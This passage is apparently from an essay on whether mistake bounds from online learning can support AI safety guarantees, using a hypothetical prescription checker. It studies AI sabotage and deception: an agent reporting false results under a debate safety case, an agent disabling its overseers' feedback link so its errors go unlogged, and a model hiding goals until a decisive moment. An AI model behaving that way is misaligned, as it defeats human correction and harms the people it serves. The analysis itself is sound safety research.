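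These are worst cases, and a class with a helpful structure can avoid them. For example, the cautious checker that starts with all ten signs also follows one rule at a time, but it makes at most ten mistakes. Without such structure, a hospital that insists on a readable rule may face an exponentially larger error budget. An imperfect mixture may not solve this either. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), total error can be of order 2<sup>K</sup> even when the average gap from the exact mixture is tiny.

 

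### When the learner acts

The bounds for prediction rely on feedback that reveals the right answer, but an agent often has only bandit feedback. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten drugs cures a disease, so ten bits identify the cure. A predictor that sees the right combination after its first guess makes at most one mistake, but a doctor with bandit feedback, who learns only whether each treatment worked, may fail 1,023 times. Chernov and colleagues give the general form of this example, in which the number of errors is of order 2<sup>K</sup>.

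Hutter derives a bound of the same order for AIXI, an idealized agent that combines Solomonoff prediction with planning. In the case he analyzes, AIXI guesses the bits of a deterministic sequence and learns only whether each guess was right. Each error removes at least about 2<sup>−K</sup> of the total weight, so about 2<sup>K</sup> errors would remove all of it.

The halving argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which compares different quantities. A predictor compares the probabilities of two possible next bits, which add up to at most 1, so a wrong guess removes at least half of the weight. AIXI compares the probability of success if it guesses 0 with the probability of success if it guesses 1. Both can be low, in which case a failure is expected and removes little weight. Hutter suspects that a bound proportional to K holds for guessing bits, where a failure reveals the right answer. The doctor's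 bound can't be improved in this way, because a failure shows only that one combination doesn't work.

Information from other sources can reduce the number of errors. Chernov and colleagues note that if the agent has already observed data x that describe the environment well, the bound falls from 2<sup>K(μ)</sup> to about 2<sup>K(μ|x)</sup>. For example, a doctor who has read a report of one successful treatment no longer has to try all the combinations. But even a small addition to the exponent greatly increases the agent's bound. An extra 20 bits for the length of the record multiplies it by about a million, while adding only about 14 to the bound on a predictor's deviation.

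An error count is also less informative about an agent's losses. Suppose an agent must first choose between two doors, one of which leads to a trap, a state from which it can't recover. A single bit identifies the safe door, but an agent that chooses the wrong one loses reward in every later round, so no bound on lost reward can depend on K alone.

### Simplicity as a source of safety

A preference for simple hypotheses keeps errors few only if the desired behavior is simple on the chosen machine. The anticoagulant checker that Jeong and colleagues tested contains 1,129 rules about drug interactions. Even at ten bits per rule, describing them takes more than 11,000 bits, so a universal learner that had to learn them would have a budget of more than 11,000 mistakes. It could have misjudged all 1,880 orders in the tests without exceeding that budget.

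A preference for simplicity tends to place errors in unusual cases, which may be the most dangerous ones. Suppose the right rule is a dose limit with an exception for patients with one rare disease, and stating the exception takes 20 bits. The rule without the exception has about a million times as much weight as the right rule. If these two rules dominate the vote, the checker will wrongly apply the ordinary limit to the first patient with the disease. One verdict may be enough to correct the checker, but only after that patient has received the wrong dose.

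The hospital can lower the error budget by supplying a database of known interactions. Rathmanner and Hutter describe how to measure each hypothesis's complexity relative to such background knowledge. Measured this way, the right rule can be much shorter but not significantly longer. The improvement then comes from the database, and a general preference for simplicity contributes little.

The budget is also hard to determine. No general method can compute K, but the length of any program for the desired behavior is an upper limit on it. A developer who can write a 10,000-bit program for the right rule knows that the budget is at most 10,000 mistakes, but could also install that program and avoid the mistakes. For behavior that nobody can write down, the budget may be finite, but its size is unknown.

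The bound is most useful between these extremes, when the developer knows the form of the rule but not its details. The hospital doesn't know which warning signs matter, but if it has good reason to believe the right rule is some subset of ten possible signs, it can justify a budget of ten mistakes. The evidence for that belief has to come from pharmacology, because the mathematics only converts the belief into an error budget.

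## Whether deployed systems meet the conditions of the bounds

Even with good evidence about the form of the right rule, the hospital has a guaranteed limit on its system's total errors only if the system learns in the way the proof describes. The proofs apply to a learner that weighs its hypotheses exactly and updates after every mistake. Most AI systems in use are neural networks, which only approximate such a learner, and their developers usually stop training them before release. Some of these departures multiply the limit by a known factor, while others remove it altogether.

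### Approximate learners

The hypothetical checker can run weighted halving exactly, because it only has to sum 1,024 weights. A neural network trained to predict sequences can at best approximate the ideal mixture of the sources in its training data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* works out how much a small gap between the two can increase the total error.

The gap, η, is measured in log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came next has a log loss of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits in that round. η is the amount by which the network's total log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's, on average over sequences drawn from the mixture. Suppose the true source has prior weight w. The exact mixture's total squared deviation from the true probabilities is then of order log<sub>2</sub>(1/w), while the network's is at most about

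1.1 × (log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) + η/w).

If the source has a complexity of 30 bits, w is 2<sup>−30</sup> and the logarithm is 30. If the gap between the network and the mixture is 0.001 bits over the entire sequence, η/w is about 1.07 million. Each extra bit of complexity adds one to the logarithm but doubles η/w. To keep η/w down to 30, the gap would have to be no more than about 0.00000003 bits.

A construction shows that errors on this scale can occur. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence of bits, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>. A second predictor agrees with the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it tosses a fair coin for each of the next N bits. Each toss adds at most one bit of log loss, and only in the one case in 2<sup>30</sup> where the opening occurs, so the gap is at most N/2<sup>30</sup>. A gap of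 0.001 therefore allows 1,073,741 coin tosses. If the true source is the one with this opening, the predictor makes all of these tosses and gets about 537,000 bits wrong.

Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem, because a sample of a million test sequences drawn from the mixture has only about a 0.1% chance of including the opening.

The network's excess error is much smaller when averaged over all sources in proportion to their prior weights. It is then at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 in this example. This is consistent with the worst case, because half a million errors on a source with a weight of one in a billion add only about 0.0005 to the average. For a hospital, the average describes most patients, while the worst case describes those whose conditions were rare in the training data.

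A developer can protect a rare group by including it more often in training. If a group of sources makes up a share λ of the training data, the average excess error within the group is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. With a share of 1% and the same gap η, η/λ is only 0.1. But the developer has to know in advance which rare cases matter. The gap may also be hard to bound, since a network trained on finite data can give zero probability to an event missing from that data. The expected gap is then infinite, although a weaker measure of approximation still yields useful averages.

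### Knowing the budget

Even an exact learner offers little assurance if its operator can't find out how many mistakes to expect. The best possible mistake bound for a class of hypotheses is its Littlestone dimension, which is hard to compute even when the whole class is written out as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each hypothesis. For a table of size n, a known method takes roughly n<sup>log n</sup> steps, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> for n = 1,000. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that no method can be much faster, even if it is allowed a small percentage error. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

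Manurangsi (2022) strengthened the result in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, showing that, under a stronger conjecture of the same kind, no fast method can beat the worst-case accuracy of always answering "one" by more than a constant factor.

Spelda and Stritecky apply this to large language models, asking whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a restricted request, such as one for dangerous instructions. In their formal model, each hypothesis is a possible response, each input is a token (a word or part of a word), and the language model has to match a safe response token by token. The error budget is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. They conclude that a user who can only send prompts can't predict the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its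 developers intend. They consider this partly good news, because attackers face the same difficulty.

Spelda and Stritecky tested a handful of prompts about one harmless question, which was what follows from the Littlestone dimension being hard to compute. They treat a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. When told which section to use, GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer in different words. With the paper attached, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and o3-mini all answered as Spelda and Stritecky had predicted. When a prompt instead contained a false hint that contradicted the paper, the answer followed the hint.

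These results show that a prompt can steer an answer, but they don't test the hardness claim, which concerns how computing time grows with the size of a class. The number that Spelda and Stritecky predict is also not a Littlestone dimension. They expect at least 13 mistakes from GPT-4o because the safe sentence is 13 steps long when split into tokens. But a complete mistake tree of depth 13 needs 8,192 different responses, and a class with only one response has dimension 0.

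A more serious gap in the theoretical argument is that a worst-case hardness result rules out a fast method that works for every class, but many particular classes are easy. For example, the ten single-sign orders are enough to show that the checker's class has dimension ten. To apply the result to a given model, Spelda and Stritecky would have to show that its safe responses form one of the hard classes. They model the responses with the same construction that Manurangsi and Rubinstein use in their proof, but give no evidence that safety training produces anything like it. Attackers also don't need to know the dimension. They need only one harmful response, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated methods for finding prompts that elicit one.

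Manurangsi and Rubinstein also conclude that no efficient learner "can commit to a concrete mistake bound", but this is true only of the best possible bound. The halving algorithm runs quickly on such a table, and its bound of log<sub>2</sub> N is easy to calculate. It is hard to find out whether a smaller bound is possible. Manurangsi and Rubinstein add that the same hardness limits the adversary, who can't efficiently find the worst sequence of questions for every class, and suggest that the mistake-bound model may be too pessimistic.

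The halving algorithm's mistake bound is too high to be useful for large neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, so the bound is 16 billion mistakes. No computer could run the algorithm on such a network either, because it would have to consult all the settings.

More specific results for neural networks depend on information that an operator lacks. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) proves that several kinds of one-layer network are learnable with finitely many mistakes. With two or more layers, no finite guarantee exists, even for networks with only a few neurons. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) obtains finite bounds that depend on the number of input features and on the smallest distance in the whole sequence between an input and the boundary of any first-layer neuron. To calculate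 such a bound, the operator would have to know the right network and every order that will arrive.

### Frozen weights and parallel copies

A mistake bound also requires the learner to change after its mistakes. A frozen checker that misjudges an order it receives once a day makes 365 mistakes a year for as long as it runs.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes freezing a network's weights as normal practice. Developers train a language model on general text, adjust it for particular uses and safety policies, and freeze its weights before release. When they have substantial new data, they usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars. Until the replacement arrives, the old network can keep making the same mistakes.

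A language model with fixed weights can still learn within a conversation, because the earlier text influences its later predictions. The bounds in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* apply to this kind of learning, but each bound covers only the errors made in one context. If a hospital starts a new conversation for each patient, the model starts again from its original prior each time and can repeat a mistake that a pharmacist corrected an hour earlier. A bound of ten mistakes per conversation allows up to 10,000 mistakes in a thousand conversations.

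Parallel copies increase the budget even for a system that keeps learning. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each run a copy of the checker, all sharing one list of rules. In each round, every copy judges one order, and the developer then collects the verdicts and updates the list.

If any copy errs, at least half of the listed rules were wrong about its order, so the update removes at least half of the list. Mistakes can therefore occur in at most ten rounds, however many copies there are. But all 10,000 copies can err in the same round, for example when every hospital receives its first order for a new drug on the same day. The limit for the whole system is

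10 rounds × 10,000 copies = 100,000 mistakes.

An adversary can reach this limit by sending all the hospitals the same single-sign order in each of ten rounds. If the copies took turns and updated after every verdict, the limit would return to ten, but the hospitals would have to wait for one another.

The same multiplication applies to a single copy with slow feedback, because the factor is the number of decisions between updates. Some of the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed had to wait eight weeks for outcomes. A checker that handles 300 orders a day and updates only every eight weeks makes 16,800 decisions between updates, so its limit rises from ten mistakes to 168,000.

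### Errors that nobody checks

Reviewing every decision takes a lot of work, so an operator may want to check only a sample. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, points out that expected regret can still be bounded if reviewers evaluate a random fraction x of the decisions, but the bound grows by a factor of 1/x.

The argument works for mistake bounds too. Suppose a pharmacist reviews each order with probability x, and the checker updates only when a review reveals a mistake. Reviews can reveal at most ten mistakes, since each revealed mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules. On average, reviews reveal a fraction x of the checker's mistakes, so the expected total is at most 10/x. If the pharmacist reviews 1% of orders, the limit is 1,000 mistakes. This limit applies to the average, so an unlucky hospital could see more.

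The factors for sampling and for parallel copies don't simply multiply. If all 10,000 copies err in the same round, a 1% sample will include about a hundred of the errors. The developer will almost certainly notice immediately, so the limit on the expected total stays at about 100,000 instead of rising to ten million. Sampling raises the limit most when errors occur one at a time.

The factor of 1/x holds only if the decisions to review are chosen at random and the checker cannot anticipate the choice. If a hospital reviews only the orders that the checker flags, x is zero for the dangers the checker misses, so the bound no longer applies.

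Reviewers' errors matter in a similar way. If pharmacists overlook a random half of the mistakes in the orders they review, the limit doubles. If they always overlook the same kind of mistake, the checker can keep making it forever. More reviews would not help, but a different kind of reviewer might.

### Whether neural networks behave like online learners

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the loss. When the loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum, and SGD has a regret of order √T against the best fixed weights. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof of this bound doesn't apply.

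Christiano conjectures that neural networks nevertheless behave roughly as if they had such a bound, at least when SGD can easily find a network that does the task well. If so, an operator could handle changing inputs by continuing to train the model. It would perform worse for a while after each change and then recover, and the total loss from these periods would stay within the bound. In 2021 he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this picture, and said that contrary evidence could change his mind.

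*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) gives the conjecture partial support. It proves a regret bound for online gradient descent on deep networks without assuming that any network fits the data perfectly. But the bound compares the learner only with the best network whose weights are close to the learner's starting weights, and the permitted distance shrinks as the network gets wider. If the only good networks are further away, the learner can satisfy the bound and still perform badly.

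The experiments by Dohare and colleagues are evidence against the conjecture. The researchers studied loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In one experiment, they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't become harder on average. On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a simple linear model, or worse, depending on the size of its learning steps.

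In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to align language models. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

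The robot's failure under constant friction is the clearest counterexample to a √T bound. Its policy after three million steps would have kept working, so that policy can serve as a fixed comparator. Once the robot fails in every episode, its regret against this comparator grows in proportion to time. The image experiment is harder to interpret because there may be no single fixed network that does well on all 2,000 tasks. In that case, a learner could have low regret and still perform poorly.

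Dohare and colleagues also found remedies. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) allowed the image network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units at each step, and it worked best on the image tasks. On the walking task, they combined it with a slight penalty on large weights because its performance otherwise depended heavily on the settings. The conjecture may therefore hold for suitable training methods, though it fails for some standard ones. But several popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the loss of plasticity worse, so an operator can't assume that a method that trains a network well will also preserve its ability to learn.

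These networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy learned. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model in every test.

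At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest declined from the first cycle on, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins roughly fits the formula

T = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × P<sup>0.83</sup>,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to more than twenty times the size of the largest model tested.

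Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. The model with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the start, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

These results damage the conjecture less than the robot's collapse does. The models became slower at learning a new language, but they could still learn it, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call the effect relatively small. A slow decline still matters for an error budget. If a system takes a little longer to adapt to each new guideline or drug than it did to the last, each change causes more mistakes than the one before, and a limit estimated during the first year will be too low for the tenth.

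The halving algorithm never restores a rule it has deleted, so each mistake permanently reduces the number of rules left. By contrast, further training can make a neural network worse at cases it had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so the network may repeat a mistake that someone corrected long ago. If this can keep happening, the number of corrections needed has no upper limit.

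### A safety case that allows for errors

A developer who can't prove a mistake bound could still argue that errors will be rare and that the setting in which the system is used can tolerate them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out such an argument as a safety case, which sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Their case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

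The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides which of them is right, and training rewards them accordingly. The judge is a person or a model that imitates human judgment. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy, because an equally capable opponent can expose false claims that a human would miss. The safety case then rests on four claims:

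1. Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this way is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on the conditions discussed above. Debate evaluates every answer and action, not just a sample, so none of the agent's errors go unreviewed. The agent retrains every k steps, and Buhl and colleagues note that the developer needs an effective way to update multiple copies of it. Their argument doesn't require an exact learner, because ε′ allows for imperfect training.

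Their bound comes from Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost and T the number of decisions. Leaving constant factors aside, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The √T term covers losses while the agent adapts, and the other term covers errors that training never removes. Suppose the worst decision costs $100, the agent retrains after every decision, and ε′ is 0.1%. After a million decisions, each term is $100,000. After 100 million, the adaptation term is $1 million and the other is $10 million. The agent's error rate is therefore limited, but its total losses can grow without limit as it keeps running.

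To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that the errors may be part of a coordinated plan. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then delivers a research paper. A version of the model trained to check papers debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company then resets the data center so the agent can't easily continue a plan from one run to the next.

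A low average error rate isn't enough for this argument, because errors can cluster. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the company retrains the agent every 100 actions. If the agent takes 50 bad actions between two retrainings, and no others in a million actions, its error rate is 0.005%, far below a limit of 0.1%. The company must also show that so many errors are unlikely to occur between two retrainings, or retrain often enough to interrupt them.

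Buhl and colleagues identify further weaknesses. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to succeed. Separate runs might coordinate despite the resets, because they use the same underlying model. Judges may also make systematic errors, which debate would then reward.

The largest gap is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, for instance by never using an argument it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case needs evidence that the agent isn't giving up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

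*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases in general tend to justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate proposal partly answers this criticism, because training and checking continue for as long as the agent is in use. The proposal also builds tolerance for errors into the system's design through the offline data center and regular resets.

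The argument depends on that tolerance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their third and fourth claims fail where a few errors can cause great harm, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in such settings.

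## When one error can be catastrophic

An operator with a mistake bound usually wants to conclude that the system will do little harm. That conclusion needs three further premises:

1. No single error does more than a limited amount of harm.
2. The learner can still learn after every error.
3. Errors are no more likely where they would do the most harm.

The proof of a mistake bound assumes the second premise and doesn't use the other two, so the operator has to find evidence for all three elsewhere.

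### How much harm one error can do

Suppose the hypothetical prescription checker makes all ten mistakes in its budget, and each has an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic. The chance that at least one of them is catastrophic is then

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

Whether the mistakes are independent makes little difference, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the ten individual chances, which is 10%. The 1% figure matters far more. To keep the overall chance below one in 10,000, the hospital would have to show that each mistake has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, and a bound on the number of mistakes provides no evidence of that.

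The bound is still valuable. Suppose each error has a 1% chance of being catastrophic. A frozen checker that errs on 0.1% of orders makes about 1,000 errors in a million orders, so a catastrophe is almost certain. A checker limited to ten errors in total has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, however long it runs. Dann and colleagues count severe errors separately from minor ones, which gives a more relevant bound, but the hospital still needs to know how bad a severe error can be.

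Control theory, which studies how to keep physical systems in a desired state, treats the number of errors and their size as separate problems. In *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, Ho, Le and colleagues (2021) consider a controller that doesn't know exactly how its system will respond. They count every round in which the system fails to meet its requirements as a mistake, and they bound the total. They note that this is a stricter standard than low regret.

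Their method combines two procedures. One picks a model of the system that fits all the observations so far, and changes its choice as little as possible when new data arrive. The other designs a controller for that model, with enough tolerance to work even if the model is wrong by up to ρ. The total number of mistakes is then at most

M(2γD/ρ + 1).

D is the largest distance between two candidate models. M is the most mistakes the controller would make if its model were always within ρ of the truth. The factor γ, which is at least 1, measures how much more the chosen model moves than the data require.

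A separate theorem limits the size of the state, meaning how far the system gets from its target. It needs an extra condition: in one step, the state's size can grow to at most α times the model's error times its current size, plus a constant β. If the system starts on target, its distance from the target never exceeds

e<sup>αγD</sup> × β × e/(e − 1).

The limit on the state can grow much faster than the limit on mistakes. When M = 3, ρ = 0.5, α = β = γ = 1 and D = 10, the controller makes at most 123 mistakes and the state stays below about 35,000. Raising D to 20 roughly doubles the limit on mistakes, to 243, but raises the limit on the state to about 770 million. These are upper limits, and actual behavior may be much better. In 900 simulated trials of swinging up a pole on a moving cart, the method performed only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true model.

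### Low regret with an unlimited peak

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, gives an exact answer for a very small system. Its state is a single number x<sub>t</sub>, such as the difference between a patient's blood pressure and the target set on a drug pump. The state changes according to

x<sub>t+1</sub> = ax<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>t</sub>.

Here u<sub>t</sub> is the controller's correction and w<sub>t</sub> is an outside disturbance between −1 and 1. The constant a determines how much of the deviation carries over to the next round, and the controller knows only that it lies between −Δ and Δ. If a is 5, an uncorrected deviation grows fivefold each round. The state starts at 0, and an adversary chooses a and the disturbances.

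Ho proves that 1 + Δ is the lowest peak, or largest deviation, that any controller can guarantee. The controller that achieves this tracks the interval of values of a that still fit the data and acts as if the midpoint were correct.

In the worst case with Δ = 5, a disturbance first moves the state from 0 to 1. The controller learns nothing about a from this, because a was multiplied by 0. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller makes no correction. If a is 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 6. Only a = 5 could have produced a jump this large, so the controller now knows a and keeps the deviation within 1 from then on. The adversary can force one large error this way, but cannot force a larger one later.

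A controller with low regret may still make arbitrarily large errors. In Ho's Proposition 10, a mistake is a round in which the deviation exceeds 1 by more than some small margin. A controller that knew *a* would make no mistakes, so regret is the number of mistakes. Ho takes the best controller and adds a deliberate push in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last. Each push causes at most three mistakes. In a million rounds there are 19 pushes, so they add at most 57 mistakes to a constant number from the early rounds. Regret grows only as fast as log T, but the deviation grows without limit because the pushes do.

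The same construction shows that a finite number of mistakes doesn't limit the peak either. Suppose the controller makes a single push of size one million and then behaves perfectly. The push causes at most three mistakes, and so would a push of size one billion.

Conversely, the controller with the best peak can have very high regret. Suppose the cost of each round is the size of the deviation, Δ is 5 and a is 1, and a single disturbance moves the state to 1/6. All of the deviation carries over to the next round, and the controller makes no correction because its midpoint is 0. It also learns nothing about a from a deviation this small, because a permitted disturbance could explain it for any value of a between −5 and 5. The state therefore stays at 1/6. A controller that knew a would remove the deviation after one round. The regret of the controller with the best peak therefore grows by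 1/6 per round and reaches about 167,000 after a million rounds, even though the patient's blood pressure is always close to its target.

These two results use different costs, but Ho finds the same conflict when both use the size of the deviation as the cost. If the pushes grow in proportion to √t, the first controller's regret grows only like √T, but its peak is still unlimited.

Deliberate experiments are common in machine learning, but here they raise the worst-case peak. With Δ = 5, a single push of size 1 at the start raises the lowest possible worst-case peak from 6 to 11. A controller that experiments for a while and then freezes its estimate also has a worst-case peak of at least 11. If its experiments are no larger than the disturbances, its worst-case peak has no limit, because the disturbances can cancel every experiment so that the controller learns nothing.

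Ho's system has one dimension and allows corrections of any size, so these figures don't apply to a real pump. But as counterexamples, they show that neither low regret nor a finite number of mistakes limits the harm from one error. That limit has to come from a separate theorem or from the system's surroundings, such as a valve that physically restricts the dose.

### Errors that end the learning

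Ho and colleagues' limit on mistakes also assumes that the system can always recover. From any starting state, a controller with a nearly correct model must be able to meet the requirements again after finitely many mistakes. A drone that has crashed violates this assumption.

The drone is then in a trap, like the agent that picked the wrong one of two doors. It can't recover, so one wrong action causes loss in every later round. The number of mistakes depends on how a mistake is defined. If it is an action worse than the best one available at that moment, the agent makes only one, because all its later actions are equally bad. If it is a round with a bad result, the agent makes one in every later round, and no finite bound can hold.

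The first standard is dangerous for a safety case because it would count no errors after the first round for an agent that loses one unit in each of a million rounds. The second standard reflects the harm, but under it no learner can have a mistake bound if it has to choose a door without any information. Algorithms that avoid traps therefore need help or prior knowledge.

A system can sometimes keep learning after a catastrophe. If the checker misses an overdose and the patient dies, the harm is irreparable, but the checker still receives the next order and can learn from the verdict. The second premise may therefore still be true for the hospital as a whole, even though the first has failed.

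Christiano worries about a failure that would prevent its own correction. Given new inputs, a model might decide that now is the time to dismantle the process meant to correct it.

Suppose an AI agent manages the hospital's software and learns by the halving algorithm. Its first mistake is to disable the connection that delivers the pharmacists' verdicts. After that, mistakes don't eliminate any rules, so the agent can repeat them indefinitely. The hospital's error log would show only the first mistake, which would make the agent appear reliable. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this agent because the agent no longer receives feedback.

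Whether this can happen depends on what the learner controls. The prescription checker can only flag an order or let it pass, so it cannot disconnect the pharmacist. An agent with administrator access might be able to. Operators can therefore support the second premise by keeping the feedback, the records and the retraining process out of the system's reach.

A trial period may not help with the worst of these errors. Christiano calls a failure catastrophic if people could never recover from it, even when it happens in a laboratory. People could not recover from such a failure whether or not the operator says the system is on trial.

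### Errors at the worst moment

The 1% chance of catastrophe in the first calculation applies to the mistakes the checker makes. A hospital might estimate that chance from ordinary orders, but the checker may make its mistakes on unusual ones.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions. An error would cost $1 billion in ten of them and $100 in each of the others. A single error costs about $10,100 on average if it falls on a randomly chosen decision, but $1 billion if it falls on one of the ten, even though the number of errors is the same.

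Errors may be concentrated in decisive rounds because such rounds are unusual, and a learner has had little chance to correct its rules for an emergency it has never seen. The learned model could also make errors more likely in these rounds. A wrong hypothesis may agree with the right one in every round until a decisive one and then give a disastrous answer, just as the two drug rules disagree about only one combination. Earlier feedback cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, and the disastrous answer would add only one mistake to the count.

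*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) explains how training might produce a model like this. Training searches a huge space of possible models for one that scores well. Some of these models pursue goals of their own and would still score very well, so the search might select one that competently pursues unwanted goals once it is in use. Demski notes that even a guarantee of very rare errors might allow an error at a very important time. Rare errors can be catastrophic if something selects them to do harm, so a prior that is excellent for prediction can still be unsafe for planning.

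A preference for simple hypotheses may not solve the problem. It does lower the weight of a hypothesis made by adding a harmful exception to the right one, because the exception adds length. But Demski doubts that harmful hypotheses are always more complex. A model that predicts people well already has to represent goals and planning, so it may need few extra bits to have goals itself. Even an excellent prior only gives reason to think that the right hypothesis is among the shortest that fit the data, and it may not be the shortest.

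Penalizing slow programs may not help either. A model could spread a long calculation over months of normal operation and change its behavior only once the calculation is done. Demski's example is a calculation that recovers a critical password from its encrypted form.

These arguments show that such a model is possible, but not how likely it is. The possibility alone is a problem for a guarantee, because the third premise has to be true of whatever model training selects.

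### Giving more weight to serious errors

Demski suggests that a formal theory could weight accuracy by importance. The halving algorithm can do something similar if the hospital knows in advance which errors are worse. The checker could flag an order whenever at least 1% of the surviving rules would flag it, instead of following the majority. If it misses a dangerous order, more than 99% of the surviving rules were wrong, and the checker eliminates them after the verdict.

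With any list of 1,024 rules, this can happen only once, because at most ten rules survive the first miss. Each of the ten then makes up at least 10% of the list, so the checker flags an order if even one of them would. The price is more false alarms. Each may eliminate only 1% of the rules, so there could be hundreds of them, though fewer than 700. For a hospital, one missed overdose and several hundred needless alerts may well be better than ten missed overdoses. (With rules that react to single signs, the cautious checker does better still.)

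This method relies on knowing the stakes before the decision, and the stakes sometimes depend on earlier decisions. For example, one wrong character can crash a working computer program, but another wrong character hardly matters in a program that already fails to run. A decisive round also won't get a high weight if nobody recognizes it as decisive.

### Staying far from irreversible actions

For high-stakes uses, Christiano hopes to find a model that never fails catastrophically, even if it makes other errors. Such a model can keep a very wide margin between its actions and anything irreversible, so it doesn't have to identify exactly where the danger begins. A drug pump, for example, could cap doses at a tenth of the lowest dose known to be lethal and leave higher doses to a doctor.

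The hope is that keeping the margin doesn't make the intended task much harder to learn, and that developers can distinguish models that always keep the margin from models that would cross it in some situation.

The second part is difficult because the dangerous situation may be extremely rare. Christiano suggests that a stronger AI system, built from many copies of a model, could search for inputs on which the model in training would behave badly. The search would continue throughout training. Once a model seemed safe, developers could freeze it and search for much longer.

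If each search has an independent 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, twenty searches will all miss it only about once in a million cases. But if all the searches share a blind spot that hides the flaw, twenty may be no better than one.

Another researcher, replying to Christiano, raised a more general objection. If people want AI to help with something large, such as preventing nuclear war, they can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a small, separate part of the job, because it depends on all of the AI's reasoning. Dividing the work into many small decisions and using voting could make occasional random errors harmless, but an AI that misunderstands the situation may get many of those decisions wrong in the same way.

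Such correlation can have a large effect. Suppose five reviewers vote on each decision and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same errors, the majority is wrong once in 100. The five reviewers make the same total number of mistakes, on average, in both cases.

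### Limiting the guarantee to low-stakes use

Operators could also choose to rely on error budgets only in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where a few errors can't do much harm. In that setting, the system's behavior matters only on average over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

His formal definition includes the lasting effects of each decision. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system makes decision y in round t and an aligned system makes all later decisions. Let ρ be the largest difference a single decision can make to this value. Let y<sub>t</sub> be the system's decision and y*<sub>t</sub> the aligned one.

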